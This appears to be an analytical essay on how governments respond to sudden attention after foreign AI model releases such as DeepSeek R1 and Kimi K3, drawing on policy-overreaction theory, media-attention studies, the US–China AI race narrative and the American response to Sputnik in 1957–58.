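# Salience shocks from foreign AI model releases and the quality of policy responses

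## What a salience shock is and how to judge a government's response to one

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. For several days it drew attention mainly from people in the field. Then, on Sunday 26 January, the American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment" in a post that Fortune (2025) reproduced. On Monday share prices fell, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. The same day, President Donald Trump spoke of "a wake-up call for our industries". David Meyer (2025), also in *Fortune*, described his administration as "blindsided". Attention to R1 had grown over the week, although the model itself had not changed.

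A salience shock is a sudden, large rise in media and political attention to an issue, whether or not much new information came with it. The term overlaps with two that political scientists use more often. A focusing event is a sudden, rare event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time. A media storm is a sudden, large and sustained increase in news coverage of one topic. Commentators call an event a "Sputnik moment", after the satellite that the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957, when they think it shows that a rival has caught up or pulled ahead, though they may be wrong.

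A model release can draw sudden attention to facts that were already public. Much of the astonishment at DeepSeek concerned cost. In a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Sam Winter-Levy cited the company's claim to have trained its model for less than $6 million on about 2,000 chips. DeepSeek had reported those numbers a month before it released R1, in a December 2024 paper on V3, the model from which it built R1. Specialists already knew the cost figure, but most ministers did not. R1 did add something new, a reasoning ability on a par with that of o1, a model from the American company OpenAI. Share prices do not show whether investors reacted to new facts or to sudden attention to old ones, because economists measure a market's reaction by price changes over an event window, meaning the days around an event, and either cause can produce a fall within it.

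In *Incomplete assessments*, a review of how two medical journals judged Covid-19 policy, Bavli, Sutton and colleagues (2026) count issue salience, meaning how aware the public is of an issue, among the conditions for major policy change. They add that a major change is not necessarily an overreaction.

### The terms of the policy debate

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone with suitable hardware can download its weights and run it. DeepSeek published them under the permissive MIT licence, as CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* notes. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is also open-weight. A government can block a company's app or website, but it cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

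Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. It is the input a government can most easily withhold, because only a few firms make the most advanced chips. Export controls are legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad, and in this debate the phrase mostly means US limits on advanced AI chips for China. The US Commerce Department's Entity List instead names particular foreign organisations, and exporters need a licence to send them controlled US goods or technology.

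Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger model. The developer needs only the stronger model's answers, so distillation is hard to stop with chip controls. It also shortens the lead of whoever is at the frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given time.

### Three hypotheses

Trump's phrase, "wake-up call", belongs to the most hopeful account of what a shock does, in which a government has neglected a problem, the shock forces it to look, and policy improves. Alex Rampell, a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, made this case four days later in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025). He wrote that Sputnik, a 184-pound satellite that did little except beep, "sounded a wake-up call", that Washington responded with an expensive crash programme, and that Americans had walked on the moon by 1969. Rampell's firm invests in American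 technology companies and would gain from a similar national effort, so his history should be checked, but that interest is not a reason to reject his claim.

Others thought the alarm was a mistake. Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*, a round-up of views from the Council on Foreign Relations, reported the argument that people should not take the company's claims at face value, since it might have used more computing power and money than it admitted. The columnist Kenan Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, wrote that the Sputnik analogy "reveals less about DeepSeek than about American neuroses". Both criticisms concern opinion, whereas the overreaction hypothesis concerns policy. Thorbecke (2026) stated that hypothesis clearly in *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI*, responding to reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese models.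 Thorbecke argued that "a reflexive crackdown" would backfire because developers elsewhere would go on using the models while American researchers could not. Thorbecke also argued that any danger from hackers would remain, since the rest of the world would still have access, and that safety talks with Beijing would suffer.

The remaining hypothesis is that a shock mainly revives existing proposals. People don't present their own plans as pretexts, so the evidence has to come from their conduct. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, collected some evidence on 17 July 2026, as Kimi K3 reached the top of coding leaderboards. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, saw the release as a warning about American regulation. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, questioned a trillion dollars of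 American AI spending and wanted Congress to investigate. It seems unlikely that one set of test results taught them such different lessons in a day. Each may be what political scientists call a policy entrepreneur, a person or group that uses a moment of attention to advance a ready-made proposal.

All three hypotheses can be true of the same episode. A proposal may be years old and still be the right remedy for a problem that ministers had ignored. To determine which hypotheses apply, an evaluator needs to know who had drafted what before the release, and when, as well as some way to judge whether the measure was good.

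### A yardstick

Political scientist Moshe Maor's *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis* (2018) defines a disproportionate policy as one with a poor fit between its costs and benefits, or between its ends and means. In an overreaction, the costs exceed the benefits. In an underreaction, the net benefit is smaller than another policy would have produced. Researchers now apply this standard to subjects as different as climate change and Covid-19.

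Those two formulas can mislabel a response. If a lavish programme achieves slightly more than it costs, but a modest one would have left a far larger surplus, the formulas count the lavish programme as an underreaction, although the government plainly did too much. The test of ends and means helps in such cases. Banning a foreign app from civil servants' phones suits the aim of keeping official data off foreign servers, but a domestic ban on downloading an open-weight model does very little to slow the company that made it.

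Christoph Meyer, of King's College London, sorts the errors by where they occur. Christoph Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, separates the assessment of the threat from the proportionality of the response, adds timeliness, and illustrates the scheme with six cases:

| Where the error lies | Too little, or too late | Too much, or too early |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the threat | 9/11 attacks; Ukraine 2014 | Icelandic ash cloud 2010 |
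| Severity of the threat | 9/11 attacks; financial crisis 2008 | Swine flu 2009 |
| Scope of the response | Financial crisis 2008 | Iraq 2003; ash cloud 2010 |
| Scale of the response | Ukraine 2014 | Iraq 2003; swine flu 2009 |

Scale is the quantity of resources. Scope is the design of the response, which fails if it defeats its own purpose or creates new dangers elsewhere. It helps to judge each question separately because a government can get one right and another wrong. In 2009 the World Health Organization judged the spread of swine flu correctly but was slow to recognise and announce that the virus was no deadlier than ordinary flu, and many countries overreacted as a result. An official can make the same kind of mistake with a foreign AI model by measuring its ability correctly but misjudging the harm that follows from it.

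In the ash cloud case, European aviation authorities made an error and soon corrected it. They applied a rule that aircraft must avoid volcanic ash at any concentration. Daily flights fell by more than 80 per cent in three days, and the closure disrupted the plans of 10 million passengers and cost the industry over $1.7 billion. Five days after the eruption, the authorities replaced the blanket rule with three zones based on ash concentration.

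Christoph Meyer also found three causes common to both kinds of failure: officials' use of lessons from a recent vivid case in a different one, institutions that each watch for a single kind of threat, and strong prior preferences about whether to act. Talk of Sputnik moments encourages the first, and policy entrepreneurs usually have the strong preferences. The evidence is suggestive at best, because all six cases were suspected fiascos that had drawn heavy news coverage and none was a well-judged response that could serve as a comparison. The same causes might also be present in successes.

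Maor's definition and Meyer's scheme together provide three terms for judging a government's response. A calibrated response fits the evidence on the threat, costs no more than its expected benefit justifies, and comes in time to matter. Given what officials could have known about the threat at the time, an overreaction costs too much and an underreaction does too little.

### What makes the yardstick hard to use

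It is hard to judge whether a government's response was disproportionate, because nobody can observe the proportionate response it did not make. Maor's overview article *Disproportionate policy response* calls this a "problematic counterfactual". The difficulty is worst for policies that work, because prevention looks wasteful when the harm never arrives. Maor suggests several substitutes, including cost-benefit analysis, survey experiments and comparison with expert standards. Maor, Tosun and Jordan (2017), in *Proportionate and disproportionate policy responses to climate change*, also point out that a policy may seem disproportionate at one time and proportionate later.

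Reviewers can also predetermine their verdict by counting only one side of the evidence. Bavli and colleagues examined 25 *BMJ* articles looking back on Covid-19 policy and found that less than 1 per cent of the text discussed the harms of the restrictions. With those harms almost entirely left out, the general verdict that governments should have done more was close to inevitable. A review of AI policy that lists only the security risks of Chinese models, or only the harms of restricting them, would have the same defect.

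A government's response should be judged on the information available on the day of the decision, because people who know how a story ended overestimate how much anyone could have foreseen. Christoph Meyer gives the example of the Rwandan genocide, where many of the supposedly plentiful early warnings turn out on inspection to have been vague or lacking in credibility. Similarly, a year after R1, Siegler's *DeepSought* could call the whole affair "more of a hiccup", but an official on 27 January 2025 could not have said so. Available information includes a public technical report that nobody in the minister's office had opened, so surprise does not excuse a poor response if an hour with a specialist would have prevented it.

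Daugbjerg and McConnell (2021) argue in *Rethinking disproportionate policy making by introducing proportionate politics* that Maor's approach neglects politics. Leaders face threats to their own standing as well as to their programmes, so in their view much of what scholars label disproportionate policy is also "proportionate politics". A minister who bans a chatbot to quiet a furious legislature may have accurately judged the danger to the government. Maor himself accepts that leaders sometimes overreact on purpose.

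Christoph Meyer had argued some years earlier that it is useful to know how politicians and publics perceive a threat, but that their perceptions cannot replace an assessment of whether the policy worked. That seems right. Daugbjerg and McConnell explain why a minister acts, but the citizens who bear the consequences still want to know what the policy achieved. Political gains should count when they benefit the public, for instance when a small gesture prevents a ruinous law. The objection still has some force, though. Whether a policy's benefits outweigh its harms depends on how much weight one gives to security, open research or trade, so two careful people can disagree about the same ban.

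### An example with invented numbers

In July 2026 analysts disagreed about how close China had come to the United States in AI. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported the view that the model could narrow the gap within "weeks". All numbers from here on are invented to show how an official might turn such a release into a decision.

Before the release, the official puts the probability that the rival is within six months of the frontier at 30 per cent. The rival then publishes a model that matches the leaders on public tests. The official thinks such a result has a 60 per cent chance of appearing if the rival really is that close, and a 20 per cent chance if it is not. The ratio of those chances, 3, is the strength of the evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by it:

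(0.30 / 0.70) × 3 ≈ 1.29, which is a probability of 1.29 / 2.29 ≈ 56 per cent.

But if distillation or coaching for the tests could easily have produced the score, the chance of seeing it from a rival who is further behind rises to 40 per cent, the ratio drops to 1.5, and the updated probability is only 39 per cent. The hundredth news story about the same score has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate. A specialist who had followed the rival's earlier papers might start at 50 per cent, give the release a ratio of only 1.3, and end at 57 per cent, almost the same as the official.

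Suppose a government is considering three measures, each of which helps only if the rival is that close. A measure is worth adopting when the probability that the rival is that close exceeds the measure's cost divided by its benefit.

| Measure | Cost | Benefit if the rival is close | Worth adopting above |
|---|---|---|---|
| More staff to test foreign models | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Tighter chip controls | 4 | 8 | 50% |
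| National ban on the rival's models | 9 | 10 | 90% |

The extra staff were already worth hiring at 30 per cent, before anything happened, so hiring them now corrects earlier neglect, as the wake-up-call hypothesis predicts. The ban is unjustified at every probability the official has considered, so adopting it would be an overreaction. Only the chip controls go from unjustified at 30 per cent to justified at 56, and they become unjustified again at 39. The decision on chips therefore depends on how the rival got its score, which makes a quick test of that worth running.

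Real officials don't have such precise figures. Christoph Meyer concedes that probabilities for novel threats have a fragile basis, but argues that officials should still weigh costs against benefits. The least certain number in the table is the benefit of 8 for chip controls, because it assumes that scarce chips are what holds the rival back. In Froman's collection, Rush Doshi described two camps who disagreed on this point after R1. The "downplayers" thought DeepSeek had drawn on a covert supply of advanced chips, so controls still mattered. The "hypers" thought it had coped with scarcity or got round the controls, and that controls were a mistake. An official could therefore be sure of the 56 per cent and still not know whether to tighten the controls or drop them. Doshi himself advised on 31 January 2025 that it was too early to weaken them.

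## What studies of media attention and lawmaking show

The invented official who weighed chip controls was already thinking about foreign AI, but most real officials are usually thinking about something else. Political scientists have spent four decades studying how a subject gets officials' attention and what happens next. They have learned a good deal about how attention produces activity, but much less about whether that activity is any good.

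### From attention to policy

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). As *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises it, Kingdon's book describes three streams of activity that run side by side. In the problem stream, problems compete for officials' attention. The policy stream holds proposed solutions. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want, and what elected officials take the national mood to be. When the streams meet, a window of opportunity opens, and a policy entrepreneur with a proposal ready can attach it to the problem before the window closes.

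Statistics or a poor evaluation of an existing programme can bring a problem to officials' notice, but often neither is enough without a push from an event. Few politicians followed the test scores of Chinese models, for example, until R1 was released. A proposal usually takes far longer to draft than a policy window stays open, so most of what gets through has to exist beforehand. If Kingdon is right, reviving old proposals after a shock is a common way to make policy and no sign of bad faith.

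Thomas Birkland, who co-wrote *During Disaster*, made the idea easier to test in a 1997 book by defining a "potential focusing event". Such an event is sudden, rare and noticed by everyone at once, and it does harm, or reveals a possible future harm, to a particular place or community. He says "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether an event will change the agenda, and many disasters don't. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, adds that these events work differently in different policy fields. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed aviation security around the world. But one-off events tend to achieve less, and policy windows more often open after officials have met the same problem several times.

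An event also has more influence when people can claim that nobody saw it coming, because they can then present a failure to prepare as bad luck. Politicians therefore have a reason to exaggerate their surprise. The alarm over DeepSeek, for example, came a month after the company had published its cost figures.

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, focus on the institution instead of the event. They argue that governments are short of attention rather than information, which agencies, lobbyists, journalists and scholars all press on them. Small circles of officials and interest groups run each policy field and screen out whatever doesn't fit their view of it. Those who wanted higher farm output, for example, once ignored the harm pesticides did to the environment. Warnings pile up without effect until something breaks the arrangement, and then policy changes a great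 deal at once. This theory is called punctuated equilibrium because bursts of change interrupt long periods of stability.

Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, describe two mechanisms behind the bursts. One is friction. A legislature can hold only so many hearings, so small signals change nothing. The other is a cascade. Once coverage is heavy enough, politicians decide they have missed something, watch one another, and rush to respond early.

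A burst of lawmaking like this is partly catching up. If a threat grew for three years while a ministry did nothing, a frantic month may only bring policy to where it should have been already. A sudden jump in lawmaking could therefore mean that the shock corrected neglect or that it caused an overreaction, and an observer has to compare the measures with the threat to tell which.

### Front pages and congressional hearings

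For a long time the evidence for this theory was indirect. Scholars saw that political attention shifts abruptly, assumed that the world's problems do not, and inferred that institutions distort the signals they receive. Walgrave and colleagues measured the signals too. They used one coding scheme to assign policy topics to the 31,034 front-page stories in the *New York Times* from 1996 to 2006 and to 15,435 congressional hearings from the same years. Then, for each of 16 domestic topics, they tested whether the topic's share of hearings each month followed its share of the front page over the previous three months.

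The researchers counted a media storm when coverage of a subject rose to at least two and a half times the previous week's level, filled at least a fifth of the front page, and lasted at least a week. Of the 112 storms in the period, they used the 61 that concerned events in the United States. They also controlled for earlier hearings on the topic, the season, how much a few stories crowded out the rest, and the share of Americans who told Gallup the topic was the country's most important problem.

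In the model without media storms, when a topic's share of the front page rose by one percentage point, its share of hearings rose by 0.44 points. In the model with storms, the increase was 0.26 points when none of the previous three months had a storm, plus 0.13 points for each month that did, so two storm months doubled the effect. Public responses to Gallup polls made no detectable difference.

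The same model contains a negative term for storms, which changes how one should read the result. Each storm month lowers the expected share of hearings by 2.4 points, and only heavy coverage makes up the loss. The published coefficients give these figures for what coverage and storms together add to a topic's share of hearings:

| Topic's share of the front page over three months | No storm | Storm in one month | Storms in two months |
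|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 points | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 20% | 5.2 points | 5.5 points | 5.8 points |
| 30% | 7.8 points | 9.4 points | 11.0 points |

A storm goes with more hearings than the same amount of steady coverage when the topic averages more than about 18 per cent of the front page (2.40 divided by 0.134), and with fewer when it averages less. A story that fills a quarter of the front page for two weeks and 3 per cent for the other eleven averages 6.4 per cent over the 13 weeks. Taken literally, the model predicts fewer hearings on that topic than if the storm had never happened, which is hard to believe. A straight line probably fits the few storm months badly at the low end. The safer conclusion is that storms matter when they are long or come in series.

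There are other reasons for caution. When Walgrave and colleagues analysed storm months and quiet months separately, the effect of coverage was 0.68 in storm months and 0.20 in quiet ones, but the difference passed only a lenient test of statistical significance. The full model explains about 5 per cent of the month-to-month movement within topics. Influence also seems to run in both directions, though more strongly from newspaper to Congress. The researchers acknowledge that a front page partly reflects real events, so some of the apparent effect of coverage is Congress reacting to the events themselves.

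These studies measured the amount of action. A committee can call a hearing at a week's notice, and a hearing doesn't commit anyone to anything. In these data, a hearing that leads to a ban on foreign models would count the same as one that leads to a budget for testing them.

### Disaster relief and gun laws

To separate the effect of news from the effect of events, researchers need coverage that varies for reasons unrelated to the events. In their 2007 article *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied American relief for about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. They compared disasters that struck in slow news weeks with those that struck when unrelated stories, such as the Olympic Games, filled the television bulletins. A disaster during the Games had to kill about three times as many people as one on an ordinary day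 to have the same chance of relief.

The study again measures volume, in this case whether Washington sent help at all. It still comes closer than most to measuring quality, because relief should follow need and the study found that it followed television coverage. It doesn't show which disasters Washington handled wrongly. Officials may have neglected victims whose disasters got little coverage, or sent too much to those whose disasters got more. The first possibility would support the idea that attention corrects neglect, and the second the idea that it causes overreaction.

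In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin compared American states that had suffered a mass shooting with states that had not. A shooting raised the number of firearm bills introduced in the following year by about 15 per cent. In states with Republican legislatures, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled. In states with Democratic legislatures, they found no significant effect on the laws passed. On this evidence, shootings gave the party in power an occasion to do what it already favoured, rather than producing the stricter laws that reformers often expect.

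That result seems to conflict with the view in *During Disaster* that school shootings get attention but seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain the stalemate by saying that on bitterly contested issues, each side floods the debate with its own version of the problem to crowd out the other's. Both accounts may be right about different legislatures, since a side that controls the chamber can pass laws based on its version.

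Counting laws, even by direction, does not measure their merit. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster does not prove that anyone learned from it, because many such laws just send more money to existing programmes without any check on whether those programmes work. They counted mentions of five diseases in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* from 1995 to 2020, and did a case study of how Congress responded to Covid-19. The pandemic had a profound effect on both the media and congressional agendas, but they saw no robust learning that would help with the next one. They were writing early in the pandemic, so that conclusion may have been premature. They did, however, assess the quality of the response, which the larger statistical studies do not attempt.

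### Deliberate overreaction and public fatigue

*Deliberate disproportionate policy response* (Maor, 2019) argues that leaders often choose to overreact, mostly when they are afraid of losing votes, whereas the work above treats overreaction as something that happens to governments. These leaders pander to what voters already think, or go further than voters do to signal how strongly they feel, and they pick issues where they can easily claim credit. Leaders also deliberately underreact to avoid blame, which can lead to a deliberate overreaction later.

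Maor adds that such policies sometimes work. In July 2012 Mario Draghi, then head of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. Markets calmed, and the bank never had to spend anything under the bond-buying scheme that followed. An extravagant promise can succeed when the people who hear it change their behaviour, but a foreign AI developer has no similar reason to do so when Washington announces something dramatic. Maor's argument is also conceptual and does not count cases, and outsiders may struggle to tell a deliberate overreaction from a panicked one. The better clues that it was deliberate are the choice of visible measures over useful ones and a leader's weakness in the polls.

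The public may respond less to repeated alarms. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a study whose abstract circulated in May 2026, used Google searches to track public interest in 18 hurricanes for a year each: six before the Covid-19 pandemic, six during it and six after. Interest was significantly lower in the two later groups. The study attributes the drop to fatigue from a flood of information, falsehood and partisan quarrelling. With only six hurricanes per period, one or two very destructive storms could shift an average. Searches also measure public curiosity rather than what officials do. If the fatigue is real, a second "Sputnik moment" should stir the public less than the first. Officials might instead become more responsive, since policy windows tend to open after repeated experience.

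### A race narrative that was ready beforehand

Arguments, like bills, can exist before there is an opportunity to act on them. Those about Chinese AI were circulating in American politics well before DeepSeek became famous. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, identifies "AI nationalism" as a recurring theme. Rijul Gupta, head of DeepMedia AI, warned senators against adopting regulations like China's. Senator Chris Coons hoped that AI built on American values would limit the spread of the "Chinese system".

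The law professor Gilad Abiri thinks that this way of talking has become a case against regulation itself. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules now to win the race and plans to deal with the consequences later. This bargain makes sense only if a temporary lead lasts, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and the security gained from being first outweighs the new dangers of deploying systems with little oversight. Abiri rejects all three assumptions and argues that if every country reasons this way, each removes its own protections and all of them end up more exposed.

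Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, wrote in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of an AI race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him with approval. A journalist who worked with him on a later paper set out much of the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article reports that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House on AI policy mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of everything from data centres to looser copyright rules.

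Two dates in the article bear on the hypothesis that shocks revive old proposals. On the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War", with a link to a five-point plan. R1 had come out the day before and had not yet alarmed the markets. Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI the day R1 was released. David Sacks later cited R1 as proof that the revocation had been right, but R1 cannot have caused it.

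The premise that the United States should stay ahead of China has also supported opposite policies. The Biden administration tried to stay ahead by denying China advanced chips. Under Trump, officials such as Sacks spoke of winning by getting the world, including China, to run on American technology. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin found a similar pattern in gun policy, where mass shootings draw attention and those in office decide which way policy moves.

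Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim concerns only the story that China is racing to reach artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and to turn it into lasting dominance. The Chinese evidence for that story is thin. Transformer notes that Beijing's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI plan, mentions neither superintelligence nor human-level AI, and that the state has made no concerted effort to pool computing power. But Chinese figures also describe AI in terms of rivalry. Abiri cites Xi Jinping's 2018 order to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and a Chinese computer scientist who in 2025 called AI a "strategic commanding height" in great-power competition. American conduct doesn't fit the story neatly either. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which would be odd if it believed the race was decisive.

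Both sides of this debate have interests at stake. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review, reports that critics complain the framing exaggerates China's abilities and serves commercial ends. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for think tanks that helped shape the Biden-era chip policy. The claim that China was catching up can be checked regardless of who benefits from it.

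Abiri cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index that show Chinese models catching up with American ones. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 17.5 to 0.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The best models were by then scoring near the maximum on MMLU, which compresses any gap, but the overall change is too large and consistent for lobbyists to have invented the alarm of January 2025. The figures are also evidence of neglect. Most of the gap on MATH and MMLU closed before R1 came out, while politicians were paying little attention, much as Jones and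 Baumgartner would expect.

Researchers and commentators still disagree about what a narrow gap implies. To Abiri it means that leads disappear within months, so giving up safety rules for one is a bad trade. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on security law, agrees that AI knowledge is "leaky" and adds that a race needs a finish line, which this competition lacks. Others conclude that the leader must move faster. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes their reasoning: once AI systems can do AI research, whoever is ahead improves fastest, and even a small lead grows until nobody can close it. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself, in a passage the paper quotes, allows that such a turning point is "plausible". The disagreement therefore depends on whether leads will keep shrinking or begin to compound, which figures from 2024 cannot settle.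 Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, argues that the competition is real but Washington's picture of it is incomplete, a position that fits the evidence better than either "fiction" or "war".

### From hurricanes to product launches

A foreign model release meets Birkland's definition of a focusing event only in part. It can reveal a possible future harm to an identifiable group, such as a country's AI companies. But such releases aren't rare, and specialists usually hear about them days or weeks before ministers do. In that respect they resemble bird flu in 2005, which Birkland set apart from sudden disasters because experts could watch the danger build. DeLeo and colleagues allow that very rapidly accumulating warning signs can affect a government much as a disaster does. R1, with its week of mounting alarm, falls somewhere between a sudden disaster and a slowly building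 danger.

The media-storm estimates apply least well to foreign AI model releases. A Chinese AI model touches on defence, foreign trade and international affairs, and Walgrave and colleagues left all three out of their analysis. They did so because earlier work had found that the press and politicians influence each other differently on these issues, and because Americans care less about foreign issues.

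The disaster-relief result looks more useful because it concerns quick decisions about events abroad that need no new law. Officials can likewise decide on export licences or ban a model from government devices while its release is still in the news. If the pattern holds, a model released in a quiet news week should draw a stronger response than an equally capable one released during an election or a war.

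The gun-law result needs some adjusting for AI. Democrats and Republicans disagree about guns but largely agree that America must stay ahead of China in AI. Party may therefore predict AI policy less well than which advisers influence the president and whether they prefer to sell chips to China or withhold them.

Hurricanes also don't react to policy, as rivals do, and no adjustment removes that difference. A rival government can retaliate, and a developer cut off from one kind of chip can redesign its training around another, so a measure that looked well judged in its first month may have the opposite of its intended effect within a year or two. Only cases with a live rival can show how a policy fares against an opponent who reacts, and the most commonly cited is the Soviet launch of Sputnik.

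## The United States after Sputnik, 1957 to 1961

The Soviet satellite surprised fewer people than the phrase "Sputnik moment" suggests. The Soviet Union and the United States had both promised to launch one during the International Geophysical Year, a programme of joint research on the Earth from July 1957 to December 1958. Begley, in *The Real Sputnik Story*, counts at least 20 Soviet announcements of plans to go into space between 1951 and the launch. Soviet representatives had also told an American official the launch site and the orbital speed. A historian quoted in American Heritage called the launch astonishing "only for the uninformed", a group that included much of Congress and the press.

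### What Eisenhower knew and what the public believed

President Dwight Eisenhower was better informed. Six days after Sputnik went up, the CIA director, Allen Dulles, told the National Security Council (1957) that the launch "had not come as a surprise". The year before, his analysts had estimated that the Soviets could put up a satellite any time after November 1957, which was wrong by a month. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, admitted that the Soviets were better at long-range rockets than the Americans had thought. He also saw an advantage, because Sputnik had passed over almost every country without a protest, which helped to establish that any nation may fly a satellite over any other. According to NASA's history of its origins, Quarles told Eisenhower that the Russians had done America "a good turn", and the president then asked about a spy satellite.

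Eisenhower also knew why America had come second. In September 1956 an Army rocket had climbed 682 miles, high enough to release a satellite, and Quarles confirmed to him that the Army could have beaten Sputnik by a year or more. *Eisenhower for Our Time*, a book on his presidency, explains that the government had given the job to the Navy, which was building a new rocket, so that scientists everywhere could share the results and the work would not delay military missiles. Eisenhower (1957), in *The President's News Conference*, told reporters that the approved cost had grown from $22 million to $110 million, and that nobody had asked for any money to speed the project up.

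He also told them that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota", but he could not give one of his best reasons. Since 1956 he had been looking at photographs from the U-2, a secret spy plane that flew over Soviet territory at about 80,000 feet. They showed no preparations for a first strike, according to American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik* (2017). He could not publish them without admitting that American planes were violating Soviet airspace.

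Without that evidence, many people believed the worst. Gallup found that half of Americans thought the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets. By early 1958 more than a third thought that Soviet missiles could wipe out most American cities within hours. Eisenhower's approval rating fell from almost 80 per cent in late 1956 to 50 per cent a year later. *Eisenhower for Our Time* describes the work of the historian Yanek Mieczkowski, who denies that there was mass panic. He blames the sense of crisis on politicians and journalists, joined by the defence industry and scientists seeking grants. The polls are consistent with his view, since people can believe that a rival is ahead without panicking. There is also evidence of calculation by politicians. HistoryNet quotes an aide who advised Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, that the issue could "elect you President"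 if he handled it properly.

### Five responses and where they came from

The National Security Council ordered the Gaither report on 4 April 1957, six months before Sputnik's launch, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the report, though it is sometimes counted as a reaction to Sputnik. The council wanted advice on shelters against nuclear fallout. A panel under Rowan Gaither, the head of the Ford Foundation, widened the subject and delivered its findings on 7 November, four days after the Soviets launched a second satellite. The report warned that the United States could be "critically vulnerable" to missiles by the end of 1959, and someone leaked the warning to the newspapers.

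The panel's shelters would have cost $22.5 billion, when the country was spending about $40 billion a year on its armed forces, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*. Budget officials calculated that the government could pay for the panel's most urgent measures over five years and still run a surplus, but that the shelters would produce a $19 billion deficit, according to minutes published by ICAAD. In January 1958 the council asked for a year's worth of further reports on shelters, air defence and nuclear forces. This was a sensible response to an expensive plan based on uncertain estimates.

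The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was a newer idea. The Defense Department created it in February 1958, with a first budget of about $520 million, to run space and other advanced projects that the Army, Navy and Air Force would otherwise have fought over. Eisenhower had put up with that rivalry for years. Within months of Sputnik's launch he had accepted both ARPA and a single director for guided missiles, so in this case the shock seems to have corrected some neglect.

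Congress created NASA, the civilian space agency, in July 1958. Officials planned it after Sputnik's launch but built it around an existing research body, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics. On 30 December 1957, James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom Eisenhower had appointed as his science adviser after Sputnik, wrote a memorandum on ways to organise space research, according to a list of documents published by American Spacecraft. Paul Dembling, the committee's general counsel, drafted much of the bill that created NASA, as participants recalled in a history published by the agency (2023).

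The National Defense Education Act is the clearest case of an old proposal being relabelled after Sputnik. On the day the satellite first orbited the Earth, Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate's education committee, wrote to his chairman, Lister Hill. He pointed out that the Senate had passed bills for federal education funding in each of the last three Congresses and that all of them had died in the House, according to a Senate history quoted by STS Infrastructures (2021). McClure suggested presenting the next bill as a defence measure. Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, who wrote the act together, then put "National Defense" in its title, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Elliott's own education bills had also stalled.

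Eisenhower signed U.S. Congress' *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (1958) on 2 September 1958. It paid for school laboratories, textbooks and student loans, and provided for 5,500 graduate fellowships over four years. Wikipedia's *National Defense Education Act* puts the cost of the main programmes at $183 million in 1959 and the total at over $1 billion. Some legislators knew that defence was mostly a "sales argument", a phrase that FEE, a libertarian group hostile to the law, takes from the debates. The defence label also led Congress to make beneficiaries swear that they did not believe in overthrowing the government, and more than 150 institutions objected.

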